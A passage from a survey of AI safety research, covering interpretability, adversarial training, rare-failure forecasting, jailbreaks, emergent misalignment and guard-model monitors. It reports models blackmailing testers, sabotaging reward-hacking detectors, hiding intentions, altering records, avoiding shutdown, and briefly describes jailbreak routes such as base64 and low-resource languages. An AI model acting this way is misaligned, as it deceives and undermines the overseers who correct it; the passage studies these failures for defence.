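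His alternative explanation, which he calls recursive generalisation, is that a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined unrelated things. When a network runs short of neurons, superposition predicts that it will combine unrelated features that rarely occur together, while recursive generalisation predicts that it will use broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars instead of several for different types.

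Cammarata tested this by training image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones did use broader categories. He also found that almost no neurons were readable in the last layer of the original InceptionV1, but 99–100% were readable in a more modern design of the same size, trained on the same data. If a shortage of neurons had caused the problem, changing the design without adding neurons should not have solved it.

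The evidence from language models is more preliminary. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles. Hindustan Times reported that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons, have one main meaning. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7%.

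These two figures measure different things. The 2023 project had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron, then tested how well a model could predict the neuron's activations from it. The 1.7% were neurons whose explanations scored above 0.7, meaning they accounted for roughly half the variation. A neuron can have one main meaning and still be harder to predict than that. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point about the jump from 1.7% to 90% in *I Can See Everything*, though he considers the work an important advance. Cammarata says the exact percentage depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

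### Tests of the claim

In November, Goodfire published a technical follow-up. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these groups to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because most random text is unrelated to any one neuron.

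A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing activations could repair. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the important activations of most neurons have a few functions that people can describe briefly, but say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. Each neuron in an MLP layer multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the numbers that represent the token. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B raises the score for "John" in two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, those about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and those about the author of the fourth Gospel.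 Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

Some evidence still favours superposition. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of InceptionV1. The SAEs separated some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features and revealed curve detectors that researchers had missed by examining neurons one at a time. In language models, earlier experiments suggested that the first layers use combinations of neurons to represent many features, while the middle layers have neurons that seem dedicated to a single feature. Both explanations may therefore be right in different places.

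The number of neurons involved is a separate difficulty. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person who could explain each neuron would still have to combine about 286,000 explanations for a single token in the largest model. The paper also found that Goodfire's model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%, when the count includes a set of neurons that Goodfire left untouched.

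Nanda's main objection is that even if researchers can make some sense of each neuron, it will be hard to guarantee that they have the whole picture. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it activates together with a representation of socks. Checking neurons individually would not reveal this, and even GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he also thinks that Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a neuron with one meaning, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic.

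Cammarata answers that understanding builds on itself, as in a crossword, because each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing. He thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out only the parts that matter for deception. This is a reasonable hope for a network's ordinary workings, but it is less reassuring about Nanda's example, where each neuron has its usual meaning and the danger comes from a rare combination.

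Such combinations may also depend on inputs the researchers did not study. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and whether its descriptions would still predict neurons' behaviour on gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A description based on ordinary text can fail under distribution shift, just as a classifier can. Goodfire's 2.9% is also an average over many tokens, so it could hide much larger effects on a few of them.

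Research on neurons has not yet overturned DeepMind's finding about simple probes either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text without using labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

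## 2022 to 2026: severe failures too rare to show up in tests

A classifier for harmful text learns from examples of harm already collected, but the worst failures of an AI system may be so rare that its developers have no examples of them. Researchers have tried to make these failures rarer and to estimate how likely and how bad unseen failures are. Such estimates are needed because n tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 3/n.

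### Training on the worst inputs

Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Adversarial training minimises

the largest, over all inputs x in a set A, of the loss on x

Group DRO does the same for a short list of groups. Here A usually contains far too many inputs to check, so developers search it for inputs on which the network does badly, train on those, and search again.

The formula covers only inputs in A, so a network can do perfectly on A and behave in any way elsewhere. For image classifiers, A has usually meant pictures that differ slightly from a training picture, which gives no direct protection against, say, a photograph taken from an odd angle. The search may also miss bad inputs inside A. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that training against one search method generally gives only weak protection against another.

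In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, gives three reasons why failures may remain. Users may try inputs that the developers never considered, or search for failures with more resources than the developers had. A capable system might also behave well on purpose whenever it suspects it is in training.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

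Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested adversarial training on a harmless task in which a failure could stand in for a catastrophe. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), a language model was given three sentences from a story and suggested a fourth. A separate classifier estimated the probability that a character was injured in the new sentence, and rejected the sentence if that probability was above a threshold. Letting through a sentence with an injury counted as a catastrophe.

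The researchers trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, mostly from fan fiction. Over three rounds they then replaced some of these with failures of the earlier classifiers, and retrained. They measured success by how long it took contractors to find another failure, with and without software to help them, and by the number of injuries the classifier missed in about 100,000 ordinary examples:

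| | First classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure, without software | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure, with software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injurious sentences missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Failures took about twice as long to find, and performance on ordinary examples neither worsened nor improved. The first classifier already missed only two injuries, mostly because it rejected any sentence with an estimated probability of injury above about 0.2%. This strict threshold did little harm, because the language model could suggest another sentence. People who compared filtered and unfiltered stories liked them about equally. A strict threshold would do more harm in a task with few good answers, where rejecting a quarter of them might leave nothing useful.

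The test on ordinary examples was also too small to rank the classifiers. Each of the four versions, including two from the intermediate rounds, missed two or three injuries.

In September 2022 the first author, Daniel Ziegler, wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team had hoped for a system that never produced an injury as far as they could tell, but "fell well short of that target". Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random examples or eliminated blatant failures. After publication, a colleague spent about 40 minutes constructing a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to pass. Ziegler regretted that the team's first blog post had been too positive.

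He suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' examples. That would make those failures harder to find without making the classifier better at recognising injuries in general. Most of the examples were also borderline, such as a remark implying that someone had been hurt the day before, so training included few of the blatant failures that mattered most. He thought training on worse failures and updating the classifier more often would have helped.

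The task was also a problem, because a classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence, and a larger model would fail less for reasons that have little to do with safety. The catastrophes that worried the team, such as a system breaking into a data centre and feeding false information to its operators, require skill, and a capable system can avoid them simply by not trying. The project is good evidence that this kind of reliability is hard to achieve, even on a simple task. Ziegler did not regard it as proof that adversarial training fails, since the team's own choices could explain the results.

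### Extending a line from the worst test results

A test that records only whether each answer was harmful throws away useful information. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to forecast failures before any had occurred. For each test input, they measured the probability p that the model would produce the harmful behaviour, and turned it into a score:

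score = −log(−log p)

A higher score means the input is closer to causing a failure. The score can be any number and always corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

Let S(τ) be the share of inputs with a score above τ. A result from statistics suggests that for many kinds of data, the logarithm of this share falls along a nearly straight line once τ is high enough:

log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line to rarer inputs. For example, they treated the highest of 1,000 scores as a score that about one input in 1,000 exceeds.

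Suppose the fitted line is log S = −4τ − 8, using natural logarithms. For an input so risky that only one in a million is worse, log S is −13.82. Solving for τ gives a score of 1.45, which corresponds to a failure probability of exp(−exp(−1.45)), or about 79%. The same calculation for other inputs gives:

| How rare the input is | log S | Score | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | −4.61 | −0.85 | 10% |
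| One in 1,000 | −6.91 | −0.27 | 27% |
| One in 100,000 | −11.51 | 0.88 | 66% |
| One in a million | −13.82 | 1.45 | 79% |

A test of 1,000 inputs can supply the first two rows, and extending the line gives the others. The developers would learn that a model that fails about a quarter of the time on its worst test input will probably be given inputs in use that nearly always make it fail. But ten scores give only a rough estimate of the slope. A line twice as steep through the same one-in-a-thousand point would give 57% for the one-in-a-million input.

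Small risks can add up across many inputs. If each of 100,000 inputs has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, although no single input looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this total risk as well as the risk from the worst input, by drawing probabilities from the test results and the extended line.

They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly measuring the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because this took little computation. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

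The difference was larger in forecasts of how common high-risk requests would be. The straight line was typically off by a factor of 6 or 7, and the bell curve by a factor of more than 2,000. A model's behaviour on typical inputs is apparently a poor guide to its behaviour on the worst ones.

The method also forecast a different kind of failure fairly well. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 90,000 sets of background instructions and asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The researchers caution that a model may act differently when it isn't choosing between two written options.

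In all these experiments, the simulated deployment was at most 1,000 times larger than the test, while a popular model may receive billions of requests. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment inputs from the same distribution, so the forecast accounts for the larger number of inputs in deployment but not for distribution shift.

### Failures that the line misses

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two ways the forecast can go badly wrong. First, the line may bend beyond the range of the test. If very high scores are more common than a straight line implies, the forecast is too low. Second, the riskiest inputs in use may be of a kind that the test doesn't contain. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a dangerous request. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, so the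 line would describe only the other prompts, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred.

This happens with real data too. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from real chatbot conversations and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

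A better formula cannot solve the second problem if common inputs carry little information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model so that the existing formula works. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of inputs at random into a small "test" and a large "deployment", make the forecast from the first, and minimise

the weighted sum of (forecast score − actual score)² over the riskiest deployment inputs

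A model could also satisfy this objective by becoming more dangerous in a predictable way. When the researchers trained a model without a safeguard and with a fixed split of the inputs, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore ignores adjustments that work by raising an input's risk score.

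They tested it in two artificial settings. In one, a language model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts were especially good at getting it to reveal the password. In the other, an agent had to reach a goal in a small grid, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. A typical test contained none of these rare inputs, but the simulated deployment almost always contained some.

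| | Password | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in squared forecast error, new method | about 60-fold | 14-fold |
| Reduction from training only to lower the risk (password) or raise the reward (grid) | less than 6-fold | 15-fold |

These are squared errors, so a 60-fold reduction means the error itself shrank about eightfold. In the grid, the special training objective did no better than ordinary training for reward until the researchers also applied a simple correction to the forecasts from both. With the correction, it reduced squared error 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for ordinary training.

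The reduction on the real toxic prompts was only 3.2-fold, using a version of the method that changes the model as little as possible. Earlier attempts on those prompts had ruined the model's ordinary replies. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters.

A model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first word or part of a word in the reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a model with a strengthened instruction to keep the secret. The original version revealed the password in 388 replies, and the retrained version revealed it in none. A more basic limitation is that the training "deployment" has to include the rare inputs. The method can make a known kind of rare failure easier to forecast, but not necessarily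 a kind that is missing from the developers' data.

### Making rare failures common

Forecasting from near misses is one option. Another is to sample inputs that are more likely to cause failures and correct for having done so, which is called importance sampling. If p(x) is how often an input occurs in use and q(x) how often it occurs in the altered sample, then

probability of failure = average over the altered sample of [ p(x)/q(x) if x causes a failure, otherwise 0 ]

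Suppose 5% of the inputs in the altered sample cause failures, and each of those inputs is 10,000 times as common in that sample as in actual use. The failure rate in actual use is then 0.05/10,000, or 5 in a million. A few hundred inputs from the altered sample can give a reasonable estimate, while ordinary sampling would need millions. "Concrete Problems" used the same kind of weights to correct for a shift between training and use.

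Wu and Hilton, both at ARC, used this method in a study of low-probability estimation, which they define as estimating how often a model's output will have a precisely defined property that is too rare for random tests to find. They studied language models with one, two and four layers, and counted it as a "failure" when a particular token became the model's top prediction, which happened on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rates, but each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

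They compared importance sampling with methods that extrapolate from activations without looking for failures. The better extrapolation method splits the final activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. It can then combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the token. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

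But importance sampling works only if it can find failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. Yet it is easy to estimate the probability of that output as 1 in 2²⁵⁶, because the scrambled bits behave like fair coin tosses.

Developers could also use these estimates to help prevent failures, by training a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, since it means finding failures and training on them. A method that does not need examples of failure could reduce failures that no search would find. Wu and Hilton therefore remained interested in such methods even though theirs had performed worse in the comparison.

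The ranking also depends on how one scores the estimates. With true probability p and estimate q, Wu and Hilton used

loss = p/q − log(p/q) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returned for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would know these probabilities in practice, and propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero.

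They also propose an estimator that divides a rare event into more common steps. For example, an event might require an activation to pass nine thresholds, where one in ten inputs passes the first and one in ten of those that pass each threshold also passes the next. Each fraction is easy to measure, and multiplying them gives a probability of 1 in 10⁹. On the same small models, this estimator usually did better than Wu and Hilton's activation method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. The older method could do better when underestimates were penalized much more, because it tended to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias, but might not if they have little time to investigate false alarms.

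Researchers can also apply importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then reweights the results to estimate how likely the original model is to give a harmful answer to a single query. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that provoking many severe failures may be dangerous, even during a test. This is more of a concern for an agent that can act on real systems than for a chatbot that only produces text.

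### Estimating failure from a network's structure

ARC hopes to avoid searching for failures by estimating their probability from the network itself, using what it calls a heuristic argument. The idea is to treat parts of a calculation as independent unless there is a known reason why they are related, and to revise the estimate when one is found. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu developed this approach in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022).

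The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates this with a failure that requires three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. The probability of failure is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

About three million samples are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions, while observing the failure itself would take about 10¹⁸ samples. But the resulting estimate assumes that the conditions are independent. If all three always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. A useful heuristic argument therefore has to account for any dependence between the conditions that would substantially change the estimate.

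This resembles mechanistic interpretability, except that no person has to understand the result. ARC expects an explanation of a large network to be about as large as the network and perhaps just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate the probability of failure, so no person would have to combine hundreds of thousands of descriptions of neurons. But someone would still have to find an explanation and a way to use it.

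ARC's target is what it calls the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that every network has a reasonably short explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. For example, if an explanation shows that only 10 of a network's 100 yes-or-no inputs affect its output, the algorithm can check all 1,024 combinations of those 10 and get the exact average. ARC expects to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained networks. But it has not proved the conjecture or formally defined which algorithms count as reasoning from structure.

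The potential benefit is greatest for a deceptive system of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines one that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC argues that even a very careful deceiver would have some small chance of mistaking a test for real use and taking a catastrophic action. That chance should still be much higher than an honest system's, because catastrophic actions are too complicated to happen by accident. Even a quite inaccurate estimate could therefore be enough to tell the two apart.

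This requires a second program that recognises catastrophic actions, and ARC says it does not know how to build one that is reliable enough. A model cleverer than that program might fool it. Distribution shift also remains a difficulty, because if developers choose a very broad distribution of inputs, the dangerous ones may be a tiny part of it, and the estimate has to be sensitive to even smaller probabilities.

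In 2024, ARC acknowledged that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments. In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues reported a clearer success in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimated the average output of simple networks without running any inputs through them. Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. It tracks the activations' averages, how much they vary, how they vary together, and more complicated relationships among several activations.

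On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was more accurate than random sampling for the same amount of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the events became rarer, as safety work would need. Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train one small network to imitate another. They hope training on such estimates could eventually make catastrophic failures much less likely.

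These networks had random, untrained weights, and their inputs followed a bell curve. The method relies on complicated relationships among the activations being small enough to ignore, and training can make them too large for that. By 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights, only the second trained, but its method for random networks did not work even on those. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the plan to find explanations of networks and use them to detect and correct dangerous behaviour "an ambitious bet".

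## 2022 to 2026: language models in situations their training did not cover

A language model has more than one training distribution, because its developers train it in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from much of the internet. In post-training, developers use far fewer examples to teach it good behavior, such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests. An input can therefore be familiar from pretraining but unlike anything in the safety training.

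Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt described early cases in *Jailbroken* (2023). GPT-4 had learned to read base64, but its safety training apparently covered little besides ordinary language, so it sometimes answered harmful requests in base64 that it refused in English. The same year, Zheng-Xin Yong and others translated harmful requests into several languages with little text online, such as Zulu. GPT-4 helped with 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with less than 1% in English. Other trained behaviour carried over better, as when OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) followed some instructions in languages that its post-training data hardly contained.

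In 2026, agents often face unfamiliar tools, roles or task lengths. A model whose safety training consisted mostly of short chats may now work for hours with a browser and a company's files. It may read only ordinary text and still face a situation that no training example covered, such as a tool failing halfway through the job. In simulated jobs, Anthropic has found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

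Where safety training gives no guidance, a model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Claude threatened people with blackmail in some of Anthropic's tests, and that the company came to believe this behavior originated in internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic says newer models no longer make such threats.

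Developers can get more benefit from their existing safety data by changing the order in which models train on it. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, starting with easy pairs, where the model's own answer was already closer to the safe one. Compared with training in random order, this reduced the rate of harmful answers on unfamiliar sets of prompts by 13.6 percentage points and the success rate of jailbreaks by 16.5 points. The gain might differ for a commercial model, because the three models tested had only 8 to 9 billion parameters and others had already removed their built-in safeguards.

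Kumar and colleagues also found that the data was often misleading. In one popular dataset, the preferred answer was unsafe in 82.2% of pairs, because it only had to be less harmful than the other answer.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow task can make it behave badly in unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. When they then asked it eight selected questions about other subjects, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about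 6%.

Control experiments helped narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure answers to the same kind of request did not become misaligned, and neither did one trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough. The misalignment apparently came from training on examples in which the assistant harmed a user who had not asked for insecure code. The effect also differed from an ordinary jailbreak. Models trained to comply with harmful requests complied much more often than the insecure-code model, but rarely gave misaligned answers to the eight questions.

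Another version wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about half the time when the phrase was present, and almost never when it was absent. A developer who did not know the phrase could have tested this model at length without discovering the misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad answers. One of the features became more active after the fine-tuning. In ordinary text, it responded mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations improved that model's behavior. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on about 120 good examples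 also removed most of the misalignment.

This suggests that fine-tuning strengthened a malicious character, one of many kinds the model had learned to imitate in pretraining. This account fits the security-class control, where the request gives an innocent reason for the flawed code. It doesn't explain why training strengthens a general character instead of a narrow habit of writing bad code. Later experiments by Anna Soligo and others suggest that the general change is easier to learn because it fits the training examples with smaller adjustments to the weights.

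The finding is one of the better practical results for sparse autoencoders, since nobody had to label examples of the "character" in advance. The experiment is less convincing as a model of real accidents, because few developers would deliberately train a product on thousands of sabotaged answers.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Anthropic studied a more realistic route in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as making a program report that it passed its tests without solving the problem. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Claude's development where the tricks could work.

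At about the same time as the model learned to cheat, it began to do worse on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reported that the model hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do this. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the code about 12% of the time.

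Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then hid part of the problem. The model behaved well in tests that resembled chats but remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating. A third remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This resembles the security-class control, because an action the user has permitted is weaker evidence of bad character.

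The study does not show how often this happens in normal development, because the researchers chose tasks they knew were vulnerable and supplied the knowledge needed to exploit them. But the tasks were real, and developers cannot be sure of finding every flaw in the large collections of tasks they use to train agents.

### Teaching principles before examples

Developers who cannot demonstrate good behaviour in every situation might instead teach a model the principles behind it. Alignment midtraining does this by training the model on many documents about how an AI should behave, after pretraining and before training on example conversations and tasks. Developers hope the documents will influence what the model infers from those examples. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in models with up to 110 billion parameters.

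Researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that ignores cost, and others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 assignments for which both motives led to the same choice, which is the kind of ambiguity that produces goal misgeneralisation. When the researchers later made the motives conflict, the largest model usually acted on the motive it had read about. It followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and maximised profit 92% of the time if it had read about profit.

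The effect weakened sharply when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model had read 190 million tokens of midtraining text, but its rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. The profit model's rate of maximising profit fell from 92% to 46%. Across the three main models, changing the mix of examples had more effect than even large changes in the amount of midtraining.

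This result is less surprising than the percentages suggest, because only the 164 assignments distinguished the two motives. The other 8,028 were equally consistent with both. A learner that gives more weight to demonstrations than to descriptions would behave this way. The result is still worrying for developers because real training data contain mistakes. If 2% of examples reward the wrong thing, the documents may not prevent a model from learning it.

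Asking the model about its principles would not have revealed the change. The charter model trained on the altered examples gave answers that showed knowledge of the charter, and that favored rules over profit, about as often as the one trained on purely ambiguous examples. Baines and colleagues compare this with an Anthropic experiment in which a model took destructive actions to earn reward but looked normal in chat-based tests.

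Midtraining also only partly compensated when the final examples left out some of the rules. The researchers demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses in those examples. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. These gains were smaller when the midtraining documents only described the two clauses instead of demonstrating them. In a second invented setting, a fictional version of the programming language Python, training on some of the new rules made models follow the others less.

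The effect of the charter documents also depended on the training method. They raised a smaller model's rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points when it learned the ambiguous assignments by copying answers, and by 8 points when it learned them by reinforcement learning without writing out its reasoning. Versions that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

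Other studies have produced conflicting results on how long the effects of midtraining last. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) found improvements on unfamiliar agent tasks that persisted through later reinforcement learning, while researchers at OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear when they trained models to reason. Baines and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once per condition and expect that leading developers have better methods. Their results are good evidence that small errors in later training can cause midtraining to fail, but weaker evidence of how often it fails in commercial models.

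### Safety classifiers can fail with confidence

If a language model's training may not generalise to new situations, a separate system, such as a guard model, can check its behaviour. A guard model is a classifier that labels a language model's conversations as safe or unsafe. It also learns from examples, so it can fail on unfamiliar inputs as well.

Some safety classifiers take embeddings as input, the lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. Replacing the model may change these numbers even if the texts stay the same. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such a change in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* by adding random noise to the embeddings of online comments. The AUROC of a toxic-comment classifier fell from at least 85% to about 50%, which is chance level. Its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of its errors had a confidence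 above 80%, so someone monitoring confidence alone could have missed the failure.

The experiment is weak evidence about real updates, because the noise was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They describe it as turning each embedding by about 1 degree. But noise of typical size 0.02 in each of 896 numbers has a total length of about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

and adding that to an embedding of length 1 turns it by about 31 degrees. Nobody measured whether a normal update changes embeddings this much. It would still be sensible to test a classifier on labelled examples whenever the model underneath it changes.

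Another approach is to train a detector only on safe text and flag anything unlike it. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) did this with about 40,000 safe texts in *Trust The Typical*. On one collection of offensive posts, their detector flagged 2.0% of the safe texts when set to catch 95% of the harmful ones. The best existing system in the comparison flagged 75.2% of the safe texts at the same catch rate.

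These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the harmful and safe test texts came from different datasets. A detector could score well just by distinguishing social media posts from instructions to a chatbot. The researchers also report consistent results in more than 14 languages, but if the safe test texts were all in English, a detector that flagged every text in another language would score well too. A harder test would keep the subject and style the same and change only whether the assistant behaves badly.

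### The MOOD benchmark

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that tests whether monitors can detect kinds of misbehaviour that were not included in their training. Existing guard models are hard to test this way because they have already trained on huge safety datasets that outsiders cannot inspect. The researchers therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted dataset and held back seven kinds of failure.

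The guard models learned from 85,164 conversations with labels of safe or unsafe. In four of the held-out sets, the prompts themselves were unusual:

- jailbreaks
- conversations in which the assistant pretended that a missing tool existed or that a failed one had worked
- conversations in which it secretly used tools, for example to send private data to outsiders
- insecure code from Betley and others' experiment

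In the other three sets, the prompts resembled those in training but the answers did not. The assistant schemed to avoid detection, flattered the user to an extreme degree, or tried to control what the user did. The researchers used another language model to check that these behaviours were absent from the training data. It flagged occasional matches, usually below 1%, and most of them were false positives.

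Each monitor scores conversations and flags those that pass a threshold. The researchers set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations, then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations it caught. A guard model based on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations when the kind was familiar, but an average of only 31.3% when it was unfamiliar.

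### Combining a guard model with a detector

Feng and colleagues then added the score from an OOD detector to the guard model's own:

combined score = guard model's score + λ × detector's score

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. They did not tune λ on the held-out failures, because that would have given the monitor information about the failures it was supposed to detect unaided.

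One detector used the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations from those for safe training conversations. Another used perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model trained on the safe conversations predicts the words of a new one. The table shows recall for Gemma 2 9B:

| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
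| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Secret tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
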